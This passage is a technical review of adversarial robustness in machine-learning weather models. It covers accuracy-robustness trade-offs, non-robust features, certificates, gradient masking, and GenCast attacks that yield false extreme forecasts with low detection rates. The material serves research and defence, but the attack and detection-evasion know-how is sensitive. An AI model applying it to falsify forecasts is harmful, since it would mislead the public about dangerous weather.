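The table compares three models at r = 1. All errors are mean squares, in units of the natural variance of y.

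| Model | Ordinary error | Worst-case fixed-target error | Worst-case true-response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response (c = 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half response (c = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No response (c = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.60 |

Halving the response lowers the fixed-target error by only a tenth, and the model is no longer perfectly accurate. The change has no benefit when measured by true-response error, because the true β predicts exactly what the perturbed state would lead to and so already has zero error at every r. The trade-off in this example comes entirely from the fixed target.

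A change at the threshold can be tiny in each input value. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.8 evenly over five million values, each changes by only 0.00036 standard deviations, which is less than 0.01 °C for near-surface temperature in the *FABLE* data. To be robust to larger changes, a model would have to respond more weakly than the true response.

That figure assumes the inputs are independent, but neighbouring values in a real analysis rise and fall together. If the forecast depends on a pattern in which 10,000 values move together, the threshold is 0.8 standard deviations at each point, which is far more than any realistic error.

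Real forecasts also have unavoidable errors, which remove the safe range below the threshold. If the unpredictable part of y is half as large as the predictable part, the best robust model weakens its response by about 4% even at r = 0.1. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy at any perturbation size, though only slightly when the perturbation is small.

The amount of data also matters. Javanmard and colleagues show that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are fewer training examples than parameters, but reduces it when examples are plentiful. Forty years of analyses at six-hour intervals provide about 58,000 training examples. It is hard to say which case a weather model resembles, because each example contains millions of values, but neighbouring values and successive analyses are similar.

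### When a fixed target is appropriate

A forecasting centre under attack has good reason to care about fixed-target error, because it measures the harm to people who use the forecast. Falsified observations change the analysis, but the real weather still follows from the unperturbed state. Even a perfect model would produce a misleading forecast if someone altered its input. The true-response error shows whether the model made the harm worse.

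A centre might therefore accept somewhat less accurate forecasts in return for protection against false data. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) calculated how much accuracy a linear model must lose to gain robustness. In their setup, too, the attacker can change the input but not the outcome. They found a level of extra error at which some linear model is already about as robust as any linear model can be, to within a constant factor, so no more accuracy needs to be lost. In the example above, this level is r²/(1 + r²) times the standard deviation of y, which is 20% of the standard deviation at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 1.

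Their result also covers attackers who must keep to patterns typical of background errors. Suppose natural weather and background errors consist of the same independent patterns. A pattern has natural variance s and error variance b, and the attacker can move any one pattern by up to r times its typical error. A nearly optimal robust model then multiplies its response to each pattern by

s / (s + r²b)

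With r = 1, a pattern that naturally varies by 3 °C and has a typical error of 1 °C keeps 90% of its effect on the forecast. A pattern with the same error that varies by only 1 °C keeps half. The model thus mainly discounts patterns whose input errors are large relative to their natural variation.

Data assimilation already discounts uncertain observations with the same formula. In the earlier thermometer example, error variances of 1 and 4 gave the thermometer a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. If the assimilation is optimal and the atmosphere behaves linearly over the forecast period, the best forecast responds fully to the analysis. A forecast model that weakened its response would discount the same uncertainty twice.

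This suggests that a centre should handle doubtful observations during assimilation, where it can give less weight to one satellite without weakening the forecast's response to the others. It would still lose some accuracy if the satellite's data were good. Standard assimilation assumes that errors are accidental, so it may give too much weight to a source that someone has deliberately falsified.

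### What fixed-target training does to error growth

Adversarial training of a weather model would normally mean perturbing an analysis and training the model to predict the same next analysis as before. This teaches the model to ignore the perturbation, and so to suppress real error growth wherever the atmosphere would amplify it.

TRADES would have the same effect, although its penalty doesn't use the correct answer. It penalizes any difference between the forecasts from the original and perturbed states, including differences that the real atmosphere would produce.

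Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual definition of robustness causes much of the trade-off in vision as well. Under this definition, the true relationship between images and labels is generally not the most robust model. They propose comparing the output for each perturbed input with the correct answer for that input, which amounts to measuring true-response error and makes the most accurate model also the most robust.

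They also show how the two measures are related. Let R_fixed be the worst-case fixed-target error and R_true the worst-case true-response error, both averaged over all inputs. Let C be the average of the largest change that a permitted perturbation would cause in the correct answer. For any ordinary measure of distance,

|R_fixed − C| ≤ R_true ≤ R_fixed + C

This is the triangle inequality from the previous section, applied to worst cases. If the fixed-target error is far above C, reducing it also lowers the upper bound on the true-response error, so fixed-target training can help at first. If the fixed-target error falls below C, the model has become less sensitive than the truth. In a small example where C was about 0.12, the true-response error fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. It began to rise once the fixed-target error, which kept falling, dropped below about 0.12.

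Developers of weather models could therefore estimate C by running a physics-based model from perturbed analyses, and stop training against attacks when the fixed-target error reaches that value. The estimate would be too low if the physics-based search missed the perturbations that grow most. The estimate would also have to use the same perturbation limits as the training.

Pang and colleagues could not apply their definition directly to photographs, because nobody knows how the correct label probabilities change as the pixels change. They trained with related measures of distance instead, and their classifiers reached the top ranks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Weather researchers have an advantage because they can use a physics-based model to estimate how the correct answer changes with the input.

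Zhang, Song and colleagues suggest that networks whose error varies more smoothly with the input might be both more robust and more accurate. That is plausible for their nuclear-matter network, because the pressure it predicts changes gradually with temperature. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a smoother weather model is better only until it responds more weakly to small changes than the real atmosphere does. The experiments with tiny errors suggest that some learned models may already be past this point.

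### Limits on certified bounds

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation can change the output by more than a stated amount. If a weather model accurately reproduces how the atmosphere responds to perturbations, that amount cannot be smaller than the largest change the permitted perturbations would cause in the atmosphere itself.

Suppose a permitted perturbation would change the real temperature by 10 °C, but a valid certificate guarantees that the model's forecast changes by at most 4 °C. The errors of the original and perturbed forecasts must then add up to at least 6 °C, so at least one forecast is wrong by 3 °C or more.

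Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a related result for models of any form. He shows that robustness costs accuracy whenever none of the most accurate models is smooth. His proof also compares the perturbed forecast with the original outcome. For a forecast of a single number, it implies

ordinary error + worst-case fixed-target error ≥ L/3

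where both errors are mean squares and L is the mean square of the largest change that a permitted perturbation causes in the forecast. If that change is typically 3 °C, L is 9 and the two errors add up to at least 3, in squared degrees. At least one of them must then correspond to a typical error of 1.2 °C or more. When Bahmani applied his approach to polynomial models, robustness became harder to achieve as the relationship between input and output became less linear. He also warns against drawing general conclusions from linear examples, in which a simple and nearly optimal model usually exists. The atmosphere is strongly nonlinear, so the linear example above may understate the problem.

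A certificate for a long forecast may also be too loose to be useful. The simplest method bounds how much a perturbation can grow in each step and multiplies the bounds. If the bound for each six-hour step is a factor of 1.5, the certificate allows growth by a factor of about 26 over two days and about 11 million over ten. Real growth would be much smaller, because the most sensitive direction changes from step to step and two forecasts cannot differ by more than two unrelated weather situations do.

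The butterfly effect creates another difficulty for certificates that limit the change in the forecast to a fixed multiple of the change in the input. In Selz and Craig's experiment with ICON, errors a thousand times smaller than normal still changed the upper winds three days later by about a third as much as normal errors did. Relative to their size, the tiny errors had about 300 times the effect, so a multiple large enough to cover them would be about 300 times larger than normal errors require.

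A more useful certificate would limit the difference between the learned model's response and a physics-based model's. It would allow real error growth and rule out only large disagreements. It would also be harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover both models.

### Measuring the trade-off in a weather model

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how forecast accuracy changes with robustness in a global weather model. Zhang, Song and colleagues attacked FourCastNet at a single perturbation size, which gives only one point on a curve relating the two. The abstract of their journal version reports that perturbations destabilized even models that were highly accurate under ordinary conditions, but this doesn't show whether making the models more robust would reduce their accuracy.

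Among the four versions of Pangu-Weather, those with error growth more like the atmosphere's made less skilful forecasts. This comparison also can't show how forecast accuracy changes with robustness, because the versions had different time steps and none was trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

Researchers could measure the curve by fine-tuning copies of one model against attacks of increasing strength. Fine-tuning would keep the cost manageable, since Zhang, Xing and colleagues note that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. The experiment would compare three ways of training each copy:

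- **Fixed target.** The model learns to predict the same next analysis from the perturbed state as from the original.
- **Physics-based target.** Researchers run a physics-based model with and without the perturbation, and add the difference between its forecasts to the next analysis. The model learns to predict the result.
- **Random noise.** The model trains on random perturbations of the same size with a fixed target. This shows whether any benefit comes from the attacks or just from extra training on altered inputs.

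The researchers would then measure each copy's accuracy on ordinary analyses, its fixed-target error under new attacks, and how far its response differs from a second physics-based model's. The second model is needed because a copy trained on one physics-based model could learn that model's mistakes.

If fixed-target training made the model more robust but made ordinary forecasts worse and the response less realistic, the linear example would be a good guide to real weather models. If training with the physics-based target reduced damaging responses without reducing accuracy, part of the original weakness would be a fault that developers can correct. If accuracy fell even with the physics-based target, the cause could be too little data, too small a network or errors in the physics-based model.

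Mean squared error favours blurry forecasts, so a model that responds too weakly may score only slightly worse on ordinary accuracy, or even better at long lead times. Researchers would also have to check whether storms keep their strength and whether the forecasts contain as much small-scale variation as real weather. Otherwise, a model that merely produced blurrier forecasts could appear to have become more robust without losing accuracy.

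A version that needs much less computing is possible with the methane molecule from Zhang, Song and colleagues' study, because VASP can recalculate the correct values for every perturbed input. Researchers could train networks on different amounts of data, with either the original or the recalculated values as targets, to measure how much of the trade-off comes from the fixed target and how much from limited data. However, a single molecule is not chaotic in the way the atmosphere is over several days.

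## Whether forecast models rely on predictive but fragile patterns

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier gained accuracy from thousands of weak inputs that an attacker could easily reverse. Several of the same researchers later concluded, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), that real photographs are full of such inputs and that classifiers are fragile because they use them. If weather analyses contain similar patterns, a model could forecast well for reasons that have little to do with how the atmosphere works.

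### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

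E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on average, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only the correlation on unchanged inputs.

To test whether classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
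2. Choose a new label at random for each training image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes the classifier assign the new label. People still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The labels were unrelated to what the images showed, so the classifier must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. In a stricter version, a fixed rule replaced each class with another, so that every dog was labeled, say, a cat. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then give wrong answers, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

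One weakness of the random version is that a perturbation towards "cat" may add faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. These traces are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because the robust features already in those images point to the wrong class.

These features could also explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a fixed-rule dataset made with the standard network ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that dataset.

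### Bugs and shortcuts

Some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fooled one classifier but not ten others of the same design. These perturbations succeeded against the target 98.6% of the time. Against a newly trained classifier, they produced the chosen label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment, training on PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while training on his own examples gave 2.5%, which is worse than guessing.

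Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. His images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black and white are 2 apart, a simple rule can distinguish the black images from the white ones even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted even the wrong labels. Changing the pixels by 0.01 then changed the network's answer for almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

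Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new classifier learned nothing useful from the perturbations that did not transfer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They made datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary classification, and three methods that learn without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden parts or removing noise. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier applied to what each network had learned, relative to the same method trained on ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of the accuracy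 and non-robust features only 31%. They therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

The robust and non-robust features both came from networks trained to classify, which may put the other methods at a disadvantage, but the robust features remained useful to those methods. This result matters for weather because GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and GenCast all train on the same task, so a pattern that helps all three may still be a shortcut specific to that task.

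### What a fragile pattern would be in an analysis

In vision, the definition of a non-robust feature keeps the label fixed. Applied to weather, it would wrongly count every fast-growing disturbance as non-robust. A better definition for weather models is a pattern that helps predict the next ERA5 analysis but to which the model responds differently than the atmosphere would. Changing such a pattern causes true-response error.

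Suppose that tomorrow's temperature in one city typically differs from normal by 1 °C. A faint pattern in today's analysis, with a typical size of 0.05 °C, has a correlation of 0.5 with that difference and is independent of everything else in the analysis. The best linear forecast multiplies the pattern by 0.5 × 1 / 0.05, or 10. If an attacker adds 0.1 °C of the pattern, the forecast moves by 1 °C. Whether that is a fault depends on where the correlation comes from:

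- **A growing disturbance.** The atmosphere really does amplify the pattern tenfold. The forecast is right to change, and a physics-based model would change too.
- **A stand-in for something the model doesn't receive.** Neither GraphCast nor Pangu-Weather has soil moisture as an input. Dry soil makes tomorrow warmer and also leaves a mark on today's air near the ground, so a network can use the mark to predict the warmth. Altering the air in the analysis does not dry the soil, and most of the forecast change is an error.
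- **A trace of the assimilation system.** ERA5 keeps some of the IFS's systematic errors where observations are sparse. A network can learn to recognize these errors and predict how they will appear in the next analysis, which improves its score against ERA5 but not necessarily its forecast of the real weather.

Ordinary analysis errors limit how much a network can rely on a faint pattern. If random errors of 0.1 °C have the same pattern, the best multiplier for the network to apply to it falls from 10 to 2. Networks are therefore likely to use large multipliers only for patterns that ordinary errors rarely resemble.

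There is indirect evidence for both kinds of artificial pattern. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite idealized learned models that lacked some variables and failed to reproduce how the system responds to outside forcing, as expected if the models relied on stand-ins for those variables. Fine-tuned models lost skill after the 2026 IFS upgrade, which could mean they relied on traces of the assimilation system, but a mismatch between old and new average conditions could also explain the loss. Nobody has isolated a particular pattern in either the idealized or the fine-tuned models.

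A weather model could also be fragile in Nakkiran's sense, without relying on any useful pattern. Weather models learn to match analyses that contain errors, much as his network learned from some wrong labels. A model that fitted those errors too closely could develop strong sensitivities that don't improve its accuracy.

### Starting states optimized for GraphCast

The closest evidence comes from a search for input changes that improve forecasts. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) started with 732 ERA5 analyses, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state so that the forecast stayed close to ERA5 for the next 14 days. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The changes were about as large as typical analysis errors.

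The optimizer may have corrected real errors in ERA5, or it may have found inputs that offset GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim found signs of both. On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics, which is consistent with evidence that the corresponding winds in ERA5 are too weak. But the variability of the changes showed the outline of GraphCast's internal mesh, and that pattern can't come from the atmosphere. Adding the average change to every analysis reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date.

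Vonich and Hakim raise the possibility that their method is a form of adversarial attack. They answer in part that attacks maximize error while their method minimizes it. This is a weak defence because a targeted attack also minimizes an error, the distance from the attacker's chosen outcome. They also report that, for one forecast, starting the search from a randomly chosen weather state produced nearly the same optimized forecast. This suggests that two weeks of weather tightly constrain GraphCast's starting state, but the same could be true of a model with unrealistic dynamics.

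In a stronger test, they started Pangu-Weather from the states optimized for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather's average error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface fell by at most 21%. That was at day 4, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. An earlier study had found similar improvements in both models, but it covered only a single heat wave in 2021, which turned out not to be representative.

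Even a perfect correction of the analysis would probably have helped Pangu-Weather less than GraphCast. GraphCast starts from two successive states and Pangu-Weather from one, so Pangu-Weather received only half of the optimized information. It also has no input for vertical motion or rainfall, and the researchers had to interpolate the states to its finer grid. The difference between 62% and 21% therefore doesn't measure GraphCast's faults alone.

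Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate the two explanations on 36 dates in 2017. They first kept the starting state fixed and fitted a small adjustment to GraphCast's weights for each date. This reduced the average error over ten days by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from changing the starting state. We therefore can't tell from a large improvement alone whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

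They then optimized the starting state and GraphCast's weights together. At each step, they kept the change to the starting state only if it reduced the ten-day error in both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If it helped only GraphCast, they discarded it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in 500 hPa height error over ten days when each model ran with its original weights.

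| How they chose the starting states | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only changes that help both models | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models, calculated before rounding, shrank from 64 to 10 percentage points. GraphCast lost more than half of its improvement, which suggests that much of the original benefit came from changes that suited GraphCast alone. Adding the adjusted weights brought its improvement back to 75%. With the unaltered analysis, however, these weights made forecasts 7% better on the first day but 9% worse on the fifth, so they did not improve forecasts in general. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the weights may be overfitted to each date.

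Some of the agreement follows from the rule, which rejected every change that did not improve Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Pangu-Weather is therefore no longer an independent test of the result. Running a third model from the chosen states would be a fairer test. The researchers also call for checks against independent observations.

### Why agreement between learned models is weak proof of physics

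If Nakkiran's result holds for forecasting, a perturbation that works in GraphCast but not in Pangu-Weather probably exploits something particular to GraphCast, provided the two receive comparable inputs. A perturbation that works in both is harder to interpret, because both models learned from ERA5 and could have learned the same stand-ins and the same traces of ERA5's assimilation system. Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts that perturbations will transfer between models in this situation. Vonich and Hakim also warn that their test could miss errors common to both models and biases in ERA5.

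Agreement between the models would be stronger evidence if the second had been trained on an archive made with a different assimilation system. A pattern that changes only the forecasts of ERA5-trained models would then probably be an artifact of ERA5. But the two archives would share many observations, and both networks might lack the same variables, so they could still agree because they use the same proxy for a missing variable. A physics-based model that includes the soil would be a better test for such proxies.

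### Physical tests of learned sensitivities

Several groups have compared a network's responses with known physics instead of with another network's responses. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classical experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from steady, time-averaged conditions, which don't resemble the training data, and added local disturbances. When they heated the tropical atmosphere continuously in one experiment, Pangu-Weather produced the Matsuno–Gill response, which is the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts around such heating, and waves that spread to higher latitudes. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics in all four experiments.

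Traces of ERA5 alone could hardly produce such a response. However, the researchers chose disturbances with a clear physical meaning, while an optimizer searches for ones that nobody would think of. Classifiers also use both robust and fragile features, so evidence that a forecast model has learned real physics doesn't rule out that it relies on fragile patterns too.

Gradients are a closer test, because adversarial attacks use them. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues studied Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe in 2010. They calculated how sensitive a 36-hour forecast was to each value in the starting state, once with a learned model and once with the adjoint of a physics-based model. The two sets of sensitivities had very similar structures, and perturbations based on them had similar effects as they developed. *Explainable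 AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) identifies the learned model as SFNO and the forecast quantity as the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. It describes the learned relationships as "somewhat realistic" and notes that SFNO's sensitivities may be smoother than the physical ones.

This is the best direct evidence that a learned weather model's sensitivities can be realistic, but it covers only one storm and a short forecast. The two models also differ in more than their physics. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* that differences in resolution, variables or starting data can also change the sensitivities in such comparisons. They cite other work that found unphysical gradients in learned weather models.

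To avoid these problems, the study used a simulated two-dimensional fluid heated from below. It trained four network designs on identical data and examined how sensitive the average temperature of a small region, 20 steps ahead, was to the starting state. The correct sensitivities came from an adjoint of the same simulation. Cosine similarity measures how well a network's pattern of sensitivities matches the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

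| Network design | Forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | Best | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | Second | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | Third | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | Fourth | about 0.3 | about 2 |

All four networks forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps. But three of the four had relative errors above 1 in their sensitivities, which is worse than assuming that the starting state has no effect. The sensitivity errors also appeared when Chen, Zhan and colleagues ran forecasts from slightly perturbed states, so they affect how a network responds to an uncertain input.

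The networks' faults are unlikely to come from traces of an assimilation system, since this fluid has none, or from stand-ins, since the networks received both its temperature and its velocity. All four networks had the same data, so the differences between them must come from their design or training. These faults look more like Nakkiran's bugs than useful features. The ranking of designs may not hold for the atmosphere, which is far more complex, but the result shows that an accurate forecast is poor evidence of a correct response.

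Chen, Zhan and colleagues also examined an El Niño prediction network, for which they had no adjoint. The network's sensitivities were consistent across events, agreed with its response to actual perturbations and matched known precursors. A network that relied on an artificial pattern present throughout the training data could pass the first two checks, so only the match with known precursors tests whether the sensitivities are physical.

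### A relabelling experiment for forecasts

None of these tests shows whether an unrealistic sensitivity helps a model to forecast. A version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could, if it used a number in place of a class:

1. Train a network on ERA5 to predict tomorrow's temperature in one region, relative to normal. A single one-day step avoids the difficulties of optimizing through a long rollout.
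2. Toss a coin for each training date. For heads, search for a small change to the analysis that raises the forecast by 1 °C, and for tails, one that lowers it by 1 °C. Keep the changes within typical background errors.
3. Label each altered analysis +1 or −1 and discard the real outcome.
4. Train a second network, of a different design, to predict these labels.
5. Give the second network unaltered analyses from later years, and correlate its output with the temperatures that followed.

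The coin makes the labels independent of the weather, so the second network can learn only from the changes. If both networks are linear and the changes follow the first network's gradient g, the expected correlation is

g·β / (σ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g))

where β holds the coefficients of the best linear forecast, Σ is the covariance matrix of the analyses and σ is the standard deviation of the real temperature. In the earlier example of a faint pattern with a multiplier of 10, the correlation would be about 0.5 if one ordinary pattern, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, explained the rest of the temperature. Now suppose the faint pattern carries no information and has a typical size of only 0.005 °C, but the first network still multiplies it by 10. Its everyday forecasts would be off by just 0.05 °C, and the second network's correlation would be close to zero.

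The attack's changes might also contain ordinary weather signals, such as slightly warmer air upwind, which would be the leakage that Goh measured. To control for this, the attack could follow a fixed rule, pushing the forecast down on dates followed by warm weather and up on dates followed by cold weather. The second network would then learn the wrong answer from any ordinary signals. If the second network's output still correlated positively with the real temperature, leakage would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers should also hide an artificial pattern in some of the training data to check that the method can find it.

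A positive correlation alone would not reveal a fault, because a disturbance that really grows is also predictive. The last step is therefore to run a physics-based model on a sample of dates, with and without the changes.

| Does the second network predict real temperatures? | Does the physics-based model respond like the first network? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The first network uses patterns that the atmosphere really amplifies |
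| Yes | No | It relies on predictive but fragile patterns |
| No | No | Its sensitivity is a flaw that contributes nothing to its accuracy |
| No | Yes | Its sensitivity is realistic, but the patterns are too rare to help, or the second network failed to learn them |

Developers could try to remove a flaw of the third kind without making forecasts worse. Removing a predictive but fragile pattern would probably reduce accuracy against ERA5 somewhat, and whether it would also harm real forecasts depends on what the pattern is. To find out, researchers could give the second network analyses from a centre with a different assimilation system and compare its output with thermometer readings. If the network still predicted the temperature, the pattern would probably be a proxy for something real, such as soil moisture, which developers could add as an input. If the network lost its skill, the pattern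 would probably be a trace of ERA5's assimilation system.

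## When gradients give a false impression of robustness

All the experiments proposed so far need an optimizer that can find harmful perturbations. If the optimizer fails to find them, a fragile model looks robust. Developers of image classifiers often mistook this kind of failure for robustness, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains how this happened. Most of the defences examined in the paper had made the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations.

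### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step of the model is not differentiable. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A classifier with this defence still had 50% accuracy under an attack that the defence's developers had designed for encoded inputs. Athalye and colleagues ran the same classifier normally but calculated the gradient as if the encoding rose smoothly with brightness. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes. They call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

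A model has stochastic gradients when it uses random numbers each time it runs, so the gradient from one run points partly in a direction that works only for that run. One defence switched off randomly chosen units in the network, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs before each step, accuracy fell to 0%.

A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. If the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the part that all runs share, a small perturbation of fixed length along that gradient achieves about 32% of the largest possible effect. Averaging ten gradients raises this to 73%, and averaging 100 raises it to 96%.

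Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a model feeds its output back through a network many times. PixelDefend, for instance, used a generative network to clean each image before classification. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and dismissed attacking the cleaning step and classifier together, partly because the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing gradients through the whole process, and cut accuracy to 9%.

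They list five signs that an attack may be failing because of masking:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradients do better than attacks that do.
- Random search finds damaging perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger permitted perturbation doesn't increase the attack's success.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs.

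### Masking in forecast models

Ordinary design choices produce all of these obstacles in weather models, though nobody built them in as a defence. The simplest case is Pangu-Weather, whose weights are public. Vonich and Hakim note that its official code can run forecasts but not calculate gradients. An attacker could rewrite the network in other software to calculate them, so the missing gradients are only an inconvenience.

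Rounding creates a staircase, much as thermometer encoding does. Neural networks often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If a model rounded its inputs this way, temperatures between one and two standard deviations above normal would move in steps of about 0.16 °C, based on the *FABLE* data. A change of 0.07 °C would disappear at more than half of these points and become a jump of 0.16 °C at the others. Automatic differentiation software normally ignores such rounding, which amounts to using BPDA, so the gradient may still be useful. But someone testing the model by comparing two forecasts could wrongly conclude that it doesn't respond to small changes.

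Numerical precision also limits how far ahead an optimizer can work. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting states, longer forecasts required finer adjustments. With 32-bit numbers, they stopped at 14 days because of diminishing returns. With 64-bit numbers, they reached 32 days, where the graphics processor ran out of memory.

GenCast combines randomness with a long calculation. It removes noise in 40 stages for each 12-hour step, so a two-day forecast takes 160 stages and starts from fresh noise four times. Deterministic models have no such noise, but their rollouts are also long. A ten-day GraphCast forecast has 40 steps, so its gradient contains the product of 40 Jacobians. A pattern that shrinks by 10% at every step falls to 1.5% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% becomes 45 times as large.

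The first step of a forecast can also make the loss insensitive to part of the input. In their study of model and starting-state errors, Vonich and Hakim point out that the starting state affects the loss only through later states. If the model removes a fine-scale pattern in its first step, that pattern barely affects the loss. Minimizing the loss then does little to keep such noise out of the solution, so Vonich and Hakim added a penalty for roughness.

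A small gradient in such a case may correctly show that the model is insensitive to the pattern. Noise in the perturbation can still weaken an attack with a size limit. If three quarters of a perturbation's squared length is noise that the model removes, the useful part is only half as long as the limit allows, and the attack has about half its possible effect.

A model that removes a pattern at one amplitude may fail to remove it at another. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, the spherical network SFNO removed random noise of one standard deviation, but its forecasts quickly diverged when the noise was ten times as large.

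### Two attacks that underestimated GenCast's sensitivity

The clearest example of masking in a weather model comes from Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast. They compared it with two earlier attacks on diffusion models. AdvDM was developed to stop image generators from imitating artists' work, and DP-Attacker to disrupt robots.

Both earlier attacks approximate the long denoising process with a single stage, which starts at a random noise level and removes all the noise at once. The resulting gradient depends heavily on that level. At a low noise level, the forecast is nearly finished and the input can change it only slightly, while a high level allows much larger changes.

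Imgrund and colleagues instead draw one noise level from the noisier half of the process and one from the less noisy half. Their approximation reduces the noise from the higher level to the lower one, then removes the rest. A two-day forecast therefore needs eight stages instead of 160. They repeat the calculation 50 times with fresh noise, using momentum, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones. This averages out some of the randomness, much as Athalye and colleagues did with ten runs per step. They also shrink the steps as the search proceeds.

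Under the same limits on added noise, neither earlier attack reached the threshold for extreme wind or extreme rain, and only DP-Attacker of the two reached the threshold for temperature. The new attack reached all three, and its lead grew as the permitted noise increased. The earlier attacks therefore gained less from the extra noise, which resembles one of the warning signs.

To find out which improvements mattered, Imgrund and colleagues removed them in turn and repeated the attack on 200 of their 1,500 combinations of target and noise limit. The table shows the average change in the forecast as a percentage of the change the full attack caused.

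| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without momentum and shrinking steps | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| Without the two-level approximation | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

GenCast was the same in every row, so the differences come from the attack. Someone who tested it only with AdvDM and DP-Attacker would have concluded that an attacker with this noise limit couldn't produce a false forecast of extreme wind or rain. The gap is largest for rain, where a tester without either improvement would have measured less than a fifth of the full attack's effect.

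The weaker attacks would also have made detection look much easier. Imgrund and colleagues estimated how much noise each attack needs to produce an extreme forecast, extrapolating beyond their limit where necessary. They then calculated how often an ideal statistical test would notice the added noise:

| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
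| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

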